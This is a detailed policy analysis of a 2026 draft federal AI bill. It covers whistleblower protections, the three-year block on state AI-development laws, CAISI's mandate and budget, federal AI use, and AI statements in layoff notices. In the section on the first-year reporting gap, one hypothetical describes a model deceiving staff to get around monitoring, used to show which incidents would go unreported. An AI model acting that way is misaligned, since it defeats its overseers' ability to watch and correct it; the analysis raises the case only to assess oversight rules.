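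The draft strongly protects whistleblowers who qualify, but it might not cover many of the most important warnings. If an engineer finds that a model can help a novice make a pathogen and the company decides to release it anyway, the engineer has no violation to report as long as the decision complies with the company's framework and no other federal law forbids it. Bullock considers this a serious defect because legal AI development could still endanger the public. He prefers a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, that also protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. He adds that state laws, including California's, already protect people who report violations, so the federal section would add little. Trahan's office has told critics it might change this part of the draft too.

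Section 113 could be read more broadly because it also refers to "any other lawful disclosure" under a statute for federal employees, and that statute covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A private employee could argue that the reference extends the same protection to everyone. But the statute was written for civil servants, and workers should not have to risk their careers on that argument.

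The Cato Institute prefers the narrower protection because a disgruntled employee could otherwise make an accusation to protect himself from a layoff. This is a fair concern, but requiring the danger to be substantial and specific would exclude vague complaints, and an employer could still defend a layoff by proving that it had other reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft, unlike California and Illinois law, does not require frontier developers to tell employees about their rights or give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

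The whistleblower protection in section 113 has no end date, but how much it protects employees depends on which federal AI rules are in force. While section 111 was in force, an employee could report under this protection that a company had ignored its own framework. After section 111 expired, ignoring the framework would no longer violate that section, and an employee who reported it could lose the protection unless another federal law applied.

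## The three-year block on state laws about AI development

In exchange for the federal duties, section 121 would bar states for three years from regulating how anyone develops an AI model. The section is less than three pages long, and no agency would be responsible for interpreting it. A company that wanted to use the block against a state law would have to persuade a court.

### What states could and could not regulate

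The block covers any law or regulation "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." No state, city or county could establish such a law, continue it in effect or enforce it. Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout pointed out in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) that the word "establish" extends the block to new laws. The ban on enforcement has no exception for earlier conduct, so California could not sue a developer during the block, even for violating SB 53 in 2026.

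Obernolte and Trahan define development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it. That includes setting the goals of training, training the model, changing its weights, and deciding whether it meets safety or capability thresholds for release. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further for a particular purpose) becomes the developer of the new version. A hospital that fine-tuned a freely available model on its patients' records would be a developer, and its state could not write special rules for that training.

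The block covers AI models of any size, from spam filters to the largest chatbot models, because the draft defines an AI model as a set of weights that a machine learning process has calculated from data. The American Action Forum wrongly describes the block as limited to frontier models. Because the federal duties apply only to frontier models, section 121 would remove state rules on the development of all other models without replacing them with federal ones.

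For example, a small company might train a model to screen rental applicants. If a state required the company to test the model for racial bias before releasing it, section 121 would probably block that rule, and no federal testing rule would replace it. The sponsors left at least some of this gap on purpose. The Office of Lori Trahan objects that California's law on training data applies to start-ups and the largest labs alike, and wants transparency duties to fall mainly on frontier developers. It adds that this would exempt open-source developers, but the draft contains no such exemption. A company that published its frontier model's weights would have the same duties as a competitor of the same size that kept its weights secret.

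States would keep three kinds of power. They could still apply laws of general applicability and existing remedies under the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. According to LawAI, experts agree that a "generally applicable" law does not single out AI, but they agree on little else about the phrase. A ban on racial discrimination in housing would qualify, so a state could still enforce it if the screening model treated Black applicants unfairly.

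States could also regulate activities "upon or after" a model's deployment, including how businesses distribute, offer or use products built on it. For example, they could require landlords to tell applicants that a model had scored them. States could also use the powers that the draft gives them, mainly the power of their attorneys general to enforce the federal duties, and could pass laws to support that work. A state might, for instance, write rules on how its attorney general's staff must handle confidential incident reports.

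### The effect on particular laws

Trahan's office published a list of state laws that the draft would affect, but news accounts of the draft's effects differ. The Washington Examiner reports that the draft would preempt California's training-data law but not Illinois's SB 315. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the list accurately.

The office's document names three California laws. It lists AB 2013, on training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks, as laws that the draft would preempt. Under a separate question, it lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that the draft would "federalize". It does not mention AB 1008, a California law on personal information in AI systems.

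As Roll Call notes, the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Section 121 has "federalization" in its title, but its operative sentence is a ban, so states could not enforce the blocked parts of a law in either group. In practice, the groups differ because the draft contains duties similar to SB 53's but nothing to replace AB 2013.

| Law or claim | Result | Main reason |
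|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Blocked | Developers must describe the data they used for training |
| California SB 53 | Mostly blocked | The required frameworks govern testing and release decisions; whistleblower rules might survive |
| New York RAISE Act | Mostly blocked | Same core as SB 53; ownership statements might survive |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly blocked | Same core, plus audits; ownership statements and whistleblower rules might survive |
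| Colorado SB 189 | Disputed, but probably mostly kept | It regulates systems that help make decisions about people, whoever trained the underlying model |
| Ordinary negligence suit | Kept | The draft preserves common-law remedies |

The draft would probably block California's AB 2013, because the summary of training data that the law requires is about how the developer built the model. California could argue that the law survives, since the draft preserves laws on activities "upon" deployment and the duty to post the summary arises when a developer makes a system available to the public, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters. But a court would probably give more weight to what the summary covers than to when it is due.

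Section 121 would block AB 2013 for three years even if the law survived xAI's pending constitutional challenge. The law has been in force since January 2026. A federal district court refused to suspend it while the case continued, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, and xAI appealed. In July, the Knight Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief in the appeal arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI systems, according to the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

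Commentators on both sides expect section 121 to block the core of the three frontier laws, but it is less clear whether it would block some other parts. The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois might survive because they govern how a developer treats workers who report dangers, rather than what it does to a model. The ownership statements that New York and Illinois require are about companies, and many incident reports will involve models already in use. SB 53's report on each new model is due before or at deployment, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains, so it falls on the boundary between development and deployment.

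The draft doesn't specify whether a court should judge a state law as a whole or part by part. If courts judged each part separately, developers would have to follow the new federal rules and the surviving parts of three state laws. That would undermine the sponsors' promise of a single standard.

Section 121 would still allow negligence suits under state law, because negligence is a common-law claim that applies to every industry. For example, if a man died after a chatbot gave him dangerous medical advice, his family could sue the developer for skipping safety tests that its competitors routinely run, even though the suit would be about what the developer did before release.

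The developer could still argue that a state claim conflicts with the federal duties in section 111 or 112, because the exceptions apply only to "this section" and do not prevent a court from finding such a conflict. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Geier*, a car safety case, but there federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices, which the lawsuit would have taken away. The draft also lets companies choose their own safeguards, but nothing in it suggests that Congress would want to protect a careless choice.

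### Models, systems and the dispute over Colorado

Colorado's law is harder to classify. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 189 on May 14, 2026, replacing the state's 2024 AI law weeks before it was due to take effect, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). SB 189 covers technology that processes personal data and produces scores, recommendations or other output used in decisions about individuals. From January 2027, if this technology materially influences decisions in areas such as employment, housing and insurance, its developers will have duties to the businesses that deploy it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

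Bullock thinks section 121 would almost certainly preempt SB 189, AB 2013, some of California's privacy regulations, and TRAIGA, a Texas law that forbids, among other things, developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, calls the block extremely narrow. Bullock often writes of laws that regulate "AI development", leaving out the word "model". The draft blocks only laws that regulate the development of AI models, which it defines as sets of weights.

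A model is only one part of most AI products. A company can build a hiring tool by adding instructions, a database and a user interface to a model that another company trained. Colorado would call that company a developer, but under the draft the company has developed a product that incorporates a model, and states could regulate that product. The reply concedes that some companies covered by SB 189 may also train models and could use section 121 to avoid part of that law.

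The reply's argument about Colorado is better because the draft's exception expressly protects laws on AI systems and products. Its argument about Texas is also persuasive because TRAIGA bars the state attorney general from seeking a penalty over a system that no one has deployed, so the state can't enforce its ban on development until the system is in use.

Bullock's argument about how courts would interpret "specifically regulating" is stronger. No existing preemption law uses the phrase. He places it between "relating to", which can cover any state law with a connection to the subject, and "expressly regulates", which covers only laws that openly name it. He expects judges to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal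 law prevented states from adding to its rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses.

A state might try the same approach with AI by forbidding companies to offer children a chatbot unless the underlying model had passed a test showing that it doesn't encourage self-harm. The draft preserves laws on offering AI products but classifies testing before release as development, so the state and the company could each cite section 121. *Harris* would help the company but wouldn't settle the case. Bullock acknowledges that the meat law's preemption clause is broader than the draft's, and the draft's findings say the concern is state regulation "specifically targeting" model development. A judge could take that phrase to mean that a law's purpose matters more than its side effects.

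If courts did look at practical effects, the outcome would often depend on whether a business could obey a state law without changing a model's weights. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that businesses often could not. It points out that businesses using another company's model have no access to its weights or training data, and maintains that only training a model differently can stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide or an image model from copying an artist.

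That overstates the problem, since a chatbot operator can filter replies before the user sees them, give the model stricter instructions, or offer parental controls. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* makes this point about Idaho's chatbot law, which Bullock thinks section 121 might block. The Idaho law requires measures such as disclosures and procedures for users who mention suicide, and it shields model developers from liability for violations by other companies that run chatbots. But to make a model unable to encourage self-harm even when someone runs it at home, a state would have to regulate training, because users who download the weights could remove any filter. Section 121 would probably block that law.

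Americans for Responsible Innovation also warns that in discrimination cases, much of the evidence is in records that only developers have. Section 121 would stop states from requiring model developers to keep special records of training. Someone suing under a general civil rights law could still ask a court to order the developer to hand over the records it had.

Trahan's office takes a view closer to Bullock's on at least one law. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their products generate. A company can often add the watermark after the model has produced an image, without changing the model's weights, and the duty applies to a product already in use. So on the narrow reading, the watermark rule should survive in full. But the office lists it as partly preempted, without identifying which part, and proposes voluntary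 federal standards instead. Judges would not have to follow the office's view, but a company could cite it as evidence of what the sponsors meant.

### When a deployed model is retrained

The American Action Forum points out that frontier systems continue to change after deployment. For example, a company might release a chatbot model in March, retrain it in June, and give users the new version in July. A state that wanted to regulate the June training could argue that it took place after deployment, since the model had been public since March. The company could answer that the retrained version was a new model, which it did not deploy until July.

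The company's answer fits the draft's definitions better. The draft equates a model with its weights, so new weights make a new model. It also treats a person who fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of the result, and that rule would have little effect if states could regulate all fine-tuning of models already on the market. But the exception for activities after deployment begins "Nothing in this section preempts", so states could reasonably argue that the exception overrides the rest of section 121.

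Under California's AB 2013, retraining or fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes how a system works, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The modified system needs new documentation when its developer makes it public. California might be able to keep this part of the law if retraining a public model counted as activity after deployment, but would lose this part too if every retrained version counted as a new model.

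Both readings lead to odd results. On the company's reading, states could never regulate the training of a product that its maker updates every month, however long the public had been using it. On the state's reading, a company could lose the block's protection for later versions by releasing the first one. Neither reading works for a model that keeps learning from its users' conversations, because its training and its use happen at the same time.

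Companies also change AI products without altering the weights, for instance by rewriting a chatbot's standing instructions or connecting it to a search engine. States could regulate those changes in a deployed product.

Section 121's definition of "deploy" raises a separate problem. It covers making a model available for "use, copying, or combination with other software." Unlike the definition for the federal duties, it is not limited to third parties and has no exception for development or assessment. Read literally, it means that a company deploys a model when its own engineers start to use it or when an outside tester receives a copy.

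On that reading, states could regulate a model months before its public release. California might even keep its rule requiring large developers to regularly send it summaries of the risks from using models internally. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since they counted safety evaluations before deployment as part of development. They could fix this by using one definition of deployment throughout, and settle the retraining question by stating whether a new version counts as a new model.

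Without such changes, courts would have to draw the boundary case by case. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the results to depend on how regulators and courts characterize each law. These cases could take up much of the three years. For example, xAI sued over AB 2013 in late 2025, and the case was still on appeal in July 2026, with no final decision on whether the law was valid.

### From enactment to expiry

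If the draft became law on January 1, 2027, the main dates would be as follows.

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The block begins. Developers must publish a report with each new model and tell law enforcement about imminent dangers within 24 hours. |
| June 30, 2027 | Deadline for CAISI to open its confidential channel for incident reports |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for large developers to publish their frameworks and hire their first auditors |
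| January 1, 2030 | The block, the duties in sections 111 and 112, and CAISI's mandate under the draft all end |

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027, so in this example they would lose most of their force that day. Audits and frameworks would not be delayed in Illinois, because the federal duties start on the same day as the state's own.

The first-year gap mainly affects safety frameworks. Under the draft, California and New York could not enforce their requirements that large developers have one, and the federal requirement would not apply until 2028. For up to a year, no state or federal law would specifically require a large developer to have a framework, so a company could weaken its existing one or stop following it.

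A state could still use general consumer protection law to sue a company for deception if it told customers that it was following its framework when it was not. But that would not help if the company openly withdrew the framework.

Some incidents would also go unreported. Suppose a developer discovers in February 2027 that its model has deceived staff to get around monitoring during ordinary use, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Without the block, the developer would have to report this to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. With the block, it would not have to report to either state, and CAISI's channel might not open until the end of June. The draft does not require developers to report earlier incidents once the channel opens. The developer might not have to report this one anyway, because deception by itself is not on the federal list.

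The gap is only partial, because the duties to report on each new model and to alert law enforcement to imminent dangers have no delay. But the reports on new models might not contain much at first, because they must describe risk assessments made under a company's framework, and companies would not need a framework for the first year.

Large developers that published frameworks before any law required them might well continue to do so. The gap would matter most for a company that published one only because California required it. Congress could close most of the gap by delaying the block until the federal framework and incident duties were in operation.

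On January 1, 2030, the states would regain the power to enforce laws about AI development. Preemption normally suspends a state law without repealing it, so California, New York and Illinois could probably start enforcing their frontier laws again without a new vote. Developers that had spent two years under federal frameworks and audits would then have to comply with the three state laws again, unless the legislatures had changed them. The Justice Department could still seek penalties for violations committed before the federal duties expired, because a general federal statute preserves liability under expired laws.

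A law passed during the block would be in a weaker position than an existing one. Section 121 forbids states to "establish" such laws, so a company could argue that one passed in 2028 had been void from the start, even if it was written to take effect in 2030. A cautious legislature would pass it again after the block ended, which would add months to the delay. Bullock thinks the laws that states would otherwise have passed from 2027 to 2029 matter more than the existing ones, because he expects AI's risks to grow and state politics to change with them.

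The block, the developers' duties, the audits and CAISI's mandate each have their own sunset clause, and the draft doesn't link them. A future Congress could therefore extend the block and let the federal duties lapse, leaving AI developers with no state or federal rules on frontier safety. The draft could prevent this by ending the block whenever section 111 or 112 expires.

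## The federal AI standards center and government use of AI

Under the draft, CAISI would license auditors, receive incident reports and advise on rules for developers. The center already exists, but Congress has never formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

### From safety institute to standards center

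The Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the think tank IFP, he also focused its mandate more on national security risks and foreign developments. By March 2026, NIST listed the center's focus areas as spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, securing the use of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries (NIST 2026).

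In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

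By October the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials said the White House had asked center staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think the move could bring the center more influence and money.

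### What a statute would add

A commerce secretary can now rename the center, change its mission or close it without asking Congress. Section 102 would write its name and duties into law for three years. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director would report every year to a House and a Senate committee on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and on new model abilities that matter for security.

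But section 102 would not have prevented most of this year's problems. The commerce secretary would appoint the director without Senate confirmation, and the draft sets no fixed term, required qualifications or protection against dismissal. A secretary could still hire and fire a director within days. The section doesn't stop staff from reporting to the White House or require the center to publish its model evaluations. It also doesn't mention the existing center, so it is unclear whether current staff and testing agreements would carry over. The FRONTIER Act proposes a more senior official, an Under Secretary for AI Security.

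Section 102 lists 27 duties, many of which overlap. They fall into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Guidelines against jailbreaks and tampering with training data; methods for labeling AI-generated content | None |
| Evaluation of US and foreign models | Security tests; comparisons of American and foreign progress | None |
| Licensing of auditors | Granting and revoking licenses; reviewing audits; referring cases to prosecutors | Binding |
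| Advice to the government | Evaluation resources for agencies; advice to the president on AI security | None |

The center would have to evaluate AI models, but it could not require companies to give it access to them, even to test a model before release. It would have to rely on public information or what companies volunteered. Licensed auditors could demand access to a large developer's systems, and the center could order an extra audit and read the auditor's supporting materials.

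Section 102 requires the center to evaluate AI systems from a "foreign competitor", a term it does not define. It defines "foreign adversary" but does not use that term in the center's duties. The center could therefore treat a French or British company's model as a foreign competitor's.

### Money and staff

The draft's $100 million a year is far more than the center has now. Congress appropriated $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, out of $1.85 billion for NIST, according to a letter by U.S. House members (2026). Trahan's office correctly called the draft's figure an order of magnitude higher than the current appropriation, but it put that appropriation at $15 million, which appears to include a loan. IFP explains that the center also received $10 million, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing technology.

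| Source or proposal | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation, fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| CAISI's funding including the loan | About $15 million |
| Obernolte's separate bill, H.R. 9363 | $20 million |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $27–28 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI | $84 million |
| June 2026 draft | $100 million |

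The British figure follows from ABC News' report that CAISI receives about one-eighth as much as its UK counterpart. With $100 million, the American center would have a larger budget than the UK institute but a smaller share of its government's spending. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's share.

Even $100 million might not be enough. IFP's estimate of $84 million covers the work that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave the center, such as building tests, running them on new models and tracking foreign progress. This work takes many people because evaluators have to find the setup that brings out a model's full abilities, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check that the score is genuine. The estimate does not cover the new duties of licensing auditors, reviewing every incident report and writing rules for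 developers. If the center spent $84 million on its existing work, the remaining $16 million would pay for about 45 people to handle the new duties, based on IFP's figure of about $350,000 per technical employee, including overhead.

Congress has not yet agreed to spend close to the draft's $100 million a year on the center. On June 18, two weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte introduced a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), to establish the center in law. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. It authorizes $20 million a year through 2032, a fifth of the draft's annual amount but for twice as long. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because he could not yet say how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security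 center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that in July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte the center "can certainly benefit from more resources".

IFP suggests that if Congress does not provide enough money, NIST could shift some from its laboratories. That would be hard under the administration's 2027 request, which would raise the center's budget to $28 million but cut the laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million (NIST, 2026).

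The draft's fees on auditors and large developers could make up for a shortfall in appropriations, since they may cover all of the center's work, including tests of foreign models. Suppose the center needed $100 million a year and Congress appropriated only $10 million. If six large developers split the rest equally, each would pay $15 million. That is a small amount for the richest companies, but it would be 3 percent of revenue for one that had just passed the $500 million threshold. The money would not be available immediately, because the director would first have to set the fees by rule after public comment.

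The draft would also help the center compete for experts. The commerce secretary could hire scientists, engineers and other professionals without the usual civil service limits on numbers and pay, though no salary could exceed the vice president's. A separate provision would remove a cap of 15 on similar appointments at NIST. Obernolte also tried to lift a cap on expert hires in his separate bill, but he withdrew that amendment too.

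The three-year sunset makes these hiring powers less effective. If the draft had become law at the end of 2026, an engineer hired a year later would have joined a center with two years left in its mandate. That might suit the short "tours of duty" that Kratsios favors, but it would make it hard to keep people who know how earlier tests and audits worked.

### The bar on using shared information to regulate

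One clause in section 102 could interfere with the draft's enforcement provisions. It applies when a company or nonprofit able to develop or evaluate advanced AI gives the center information under the list of 27 duties. The center could not publish the information without that organization's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information "to regulate an activity of such entity" if the information relates to that activity.

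Some protection of this kind makes sense because the center has no power to demand access, so its tests depend on companies' cooperation. A developer might let the center test an unreleased model and give it notes on the model's weaknesses. If prosecutors could use those notes against the company, its lawyers would probably tell it to share only what the law required.

But the same list of duties includes reviewing audit results and referring cases to the US attorney general. A large developer must file its own report after each audit. If the government sued, the developer could argue that no government may use this report to regulate it, because it supplied the report under that list. If that argument succeeded, the center would have to refer cases in which prosecutors could not use the developer's own report. The auditor's report would be easier to use, because the clause protects whoever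 supplied the information, which in that case is the auditor.

A court would probably reject the developer's argument, because judges try to avoid reading one part of a law in a way that defeats another. Section 112 also gives audit reports their own exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which would be largely unnecessary if the clause in section 102 already covered them. The argument is even weaker for incident reports, since section 111 requires them and the list of duties does not mention them. The most sensible reading is that the clause covers only what companies share voluntarily.

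Even on that reading, the clause could block a legitimate case. Suppose a company gives the center data showing that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, then publishes a report denying it. The draft punishes the false statement only if the company knew it was false, and the data might be the best proof that it did. Because the clause protects "information", not just the center's copy, the company could object even if prosecutors obtained the same data by subpoena. A company that expected legal trouble would therefore have a reason to give the center its most damaging documents.

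The company would still have to show that suing it counts as regulating it. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, which the draft would extend, contains a similar bar that expressly covers enforcement actions but mainly protects lawful activities. The draft's clause mentions neither enforcement nor lawfulness, so prosecutors could argue that a lawsuit is not regulation, and companies could claim protection for illegal conduct. The sponsors could resolve most of this uncertainty by excluding from the clause information that sections 111 and 112 require and anything the government obtains independently.

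### The government's own use of AI

The draft imposes few binding rules on agencies that use AI. It does not require an agency to test a system before using it, tell people when it was used in a decision about them, or stop using one that fails. The relevant sections mostly require reports and voluntary programs, although FedScoop described the draft as calling for accountability in government AI adoption.

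Section 122 gives the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, a year to report on obstacles to AI innovation. The GAO would evaluate agencies' progress in adopting AI, give examples of how AI helps them, such as in fighting fraud, and identify laws that burden AI, including energy and infrastructure laws. The section's title refers to a study of "risks and obstacles", but the list of what the report must cover doesn't include risks. For example, the GAO could describe an AI system that caught fraudulent benefit claims without having to report how many honest claimants it wrongly accused.

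CAISI would produce resources to help agencies evaluate AI systems and would hold meetings twice a year where agencies and companies could share methods. It would also help agencies develop best practices, which the draft calls voluntary, and agencies would not have to use any of this help.

Under section 123, NIST would run a pilot program to create a standard template for documenting AI models. The template might include a model's name, developer, release date, supported languages and terms of service. Users could complete only the parts that suited them, and agencies would not have to ask vendors for a completed template. The only suggested item about training data is its cutoff date. By contrast, California's AB 2013, which the draft would probably block, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

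Sections 401 to 403 deal with testbeds, facilities where researchers can try out AI systems under controlled conditions. The Energy Department and NIST would have a year to set up a joint program using the national laboratories, including classified facilities if necessary. The program would prioritize finding security weaknesses, particularly those related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Companies could volunteer their general-purpose models, AI agents and robots for testing.

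The program would also have to consider whether its tests could apply to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. This is useful because a specialized model for designing genes could help someone make a pathogen but would fall outside the draft's frontier duties, which cover only general-purpose models. However, the program would not have to run the tests it considers, and the developer would not have to take part.

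The testbed program would last seven years, more than twice as long as CAISI's mandate, but section 401 authorizes no money for it. NIST would have to reimburse the Energy Department for the use of its laboratories unless the commerce secretary, whose department includes NIST, waived the payment. Section 403 requires a progress report within a year of enactment, which is also the deadline for starting the program, so there might be almost no progress to report.

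Section 432 sets the firmest rule for agencies. It covers "temporary fellows", which the draft defines as contractors, consultants and others who work for an agency without being federal employees. Before a fellow did AI work under the act, the fellow and the agency head would both have to certify that the fellow would not perform an inherently governmental function, meaning work that only federal officials should do. For example, an engineer on loan from an AI company could probably help CAISI design a test, but could not decide whether to license an auditor.

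The agency would send each certification to the White House budget office and to Congress. Every year, its inspector general would report how many fellows it used, what they did and who paid them. The reports could reveal that a company was paying people inside the center that oversees it. Lori Trahan's office describes the rule as covering any AI-related work for an agency, but the text covers only work under the act. A contractor working under another law to build an AI system that screens veterans' benefit claims would need no certification.

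## Provisions on workers, fraud, cybersecurity and research

Most of the remaining pages direct the government to study, count or fund something. Title II, on the workforce, takes up almost a third of the draft. Only a few provisions in these parts would change what private parties must do or the penalties they risk.

| Subject | Binding on private parties | Studies, grants and programs |
|---|---|---|
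| Work | A statement about AI in mass layoff notices | Job forecasts, surveys, education grants, a study of aid for displaced workers |
| Fraud and speech | Higher fines for crimes committed with AI | A study of government pressure on AI platforms |
| Cybersecurity | Access to AI models for maintainers of critical open-source software | Voluntary sharing of threat information, grants, a report on security |
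| Research and standards | None | Shared computing, public data sets, prizes, coalitions with allies |

### AI in layoff notices

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a layoff affecting at least 50 workers at one location, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). A layoff of fewer than 500 people requires notice only if it also affects at least a third of the site's workforce.

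Section 251 would require employers to add a statement to the notice whenever AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff. The employer would have to describe the AI and its use, estimate the percentage of job losses attributable to it, and list any steps taken beforehand to retrain workers. The employer would not have to retrain anyone, and a good-faith statement would be enough. The Labor Department would have 300 days to issue guidance on identifying a substantial factor and estimating the percentage. The rule would apply to notices issued a year or more after enactment, with no end date.

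Suppose an insurer has 300 people in a claims office, each handling 100 claims a month. It loses a large client, and monthly claims fall from 30,000 to 24,000. It also introduces an AI system that lets each person handle a third more claims. The office now needs 180 people, so the insurer lays off 120. AI accounts for 60 of those layoffs if the insurer counts the lost client first, or 75 if it counts the AI system first.

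| Counted first | Jobs lost to the client's departure | Jobs lost to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's departure | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| The AI system | 45 | 75 | 62.5% |

An employer could give either estimate honestly. The department could resolve the difference by telling employers to compare their remaining staff with the staff they would have needed without AI. By that method, AI accounts for 60 of the insurer's 120 job losses, or 50 percent, because the insurer would have needed 240 people without it.

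Other cases would be harder. A company might cut staff because it expects AI to do their work next year, because it needs the money for computing, or because it has lost customers to a competitor's AI. The guidance would have to specify whether AI was a substantial factor in each case.

New York's experience suggests that many employers would not report AI as a cause of layoffs. Since March 2025, the state's layoff form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses and, if so, which technology. In about a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

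Companies mention AI more freely elsewhere. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 142,393 US job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). These national counts cover different employers from New York's, so they don't prove that anyone in New York hid anything. Still, a company may like to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient but prefer not to tell a regulator. Some companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which would make the national count too high.

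The draft would at least give employers guidance. The law firm Littler noted that New York's original proposal gave none on how to present the information. But the draft gives employers little reason to be candid. Workers enforce the WARN Act by suing, and an employer could defend a low estimate as one made in good faith. Under Section 251, employers would still send the notices to workers and to state and local officials, not to the Labor Department, so someone would have to collect the statements from every state to produce a national figure.

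Section 251 mentions only mass layoffs, which leaves a larger gap. The WARN Act distinguishes mass layoffs from plant closings, which include shutting down a single operating unit if at least 50 people lose their jobs. If the insurer replaced its entire claims department with AI, it would apparently not have to mention AI in its notice.

State rules are broader in this respect. New York also requires notices for plant closings and relocations (Gutstein and Uddin, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, 2025). California's SB 951, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, covers relocations and terminations as well as mass layoffs, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The draft would leave these laws in force because it would block only state laws on model development.

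Layoff notices cannot show that a company has stopped hiring. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). The bill's sponsors later joined labor leaders in urging Governor Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

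### Forecasts and aid for displaced workers

The draft authorizes a total of $53.5 million over fiscal years 2026 to 2030 for research on AI's effect on jobs. That is about half of what CAISI would get in a single year. The money would pay for new statistics, up to 20 AI experts at the Labor Department, and prizes for tests of how well AI can do particular jobs. A new research hub and new questions in federal surveys would get no additional money.

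The largest sum, $18 million, is for employment forecasts. The Labor Department would have 240 days to list at least 15 occupations where studying AI's effects more closely would be especially valuable. Every year it would publish a forecast range for employment in each occupation two, four and eight years ahead. The range would normally run from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so the forecaster sees a 60 percent chance that employment will fall within it.

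For example, the department might predict that an occupation with 400,000 workers will have between 310,000 and 390,000 in four years. If its judgment is sound, about 9 of its 15 ranges should contain the true number. If only 4 do, the department was probably overconfident, and if all 15 do, the ranges were probably too wide to be very useful.

The department would have to publish scores for its forecasts and compare them with simple alternatives, such as extending the past trend or asking a language model. This is one of the best-designed parts of the draft, because officials could not quietly drop a bad forecast. But the duty to publish scores ends ten years after enactment, and the first forecasts might not appear for 14 months. If so, only the first set of eight-year forecasts would come due before the duty ends.

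States and local boards that receive certain federal training funds would have to consider the new information when they update their lists of in-demand occupations. A state might then stop promoting a course for a job that is forecast to shrink.

For people who have already lost their jobs, the draft offers only research. Section 255 authorizes $1 million to study a Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program, modeled partly on federal aid for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The study would examine how to decide quickly who qualifies, what help works, and what it would cost. The draft gives the Labor Department 12 months to arrange the study and two years to publish the results, although the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists 12 months as the deadline for completing it. A separate report, due after 18 months, would cover broader options such as wage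 insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.

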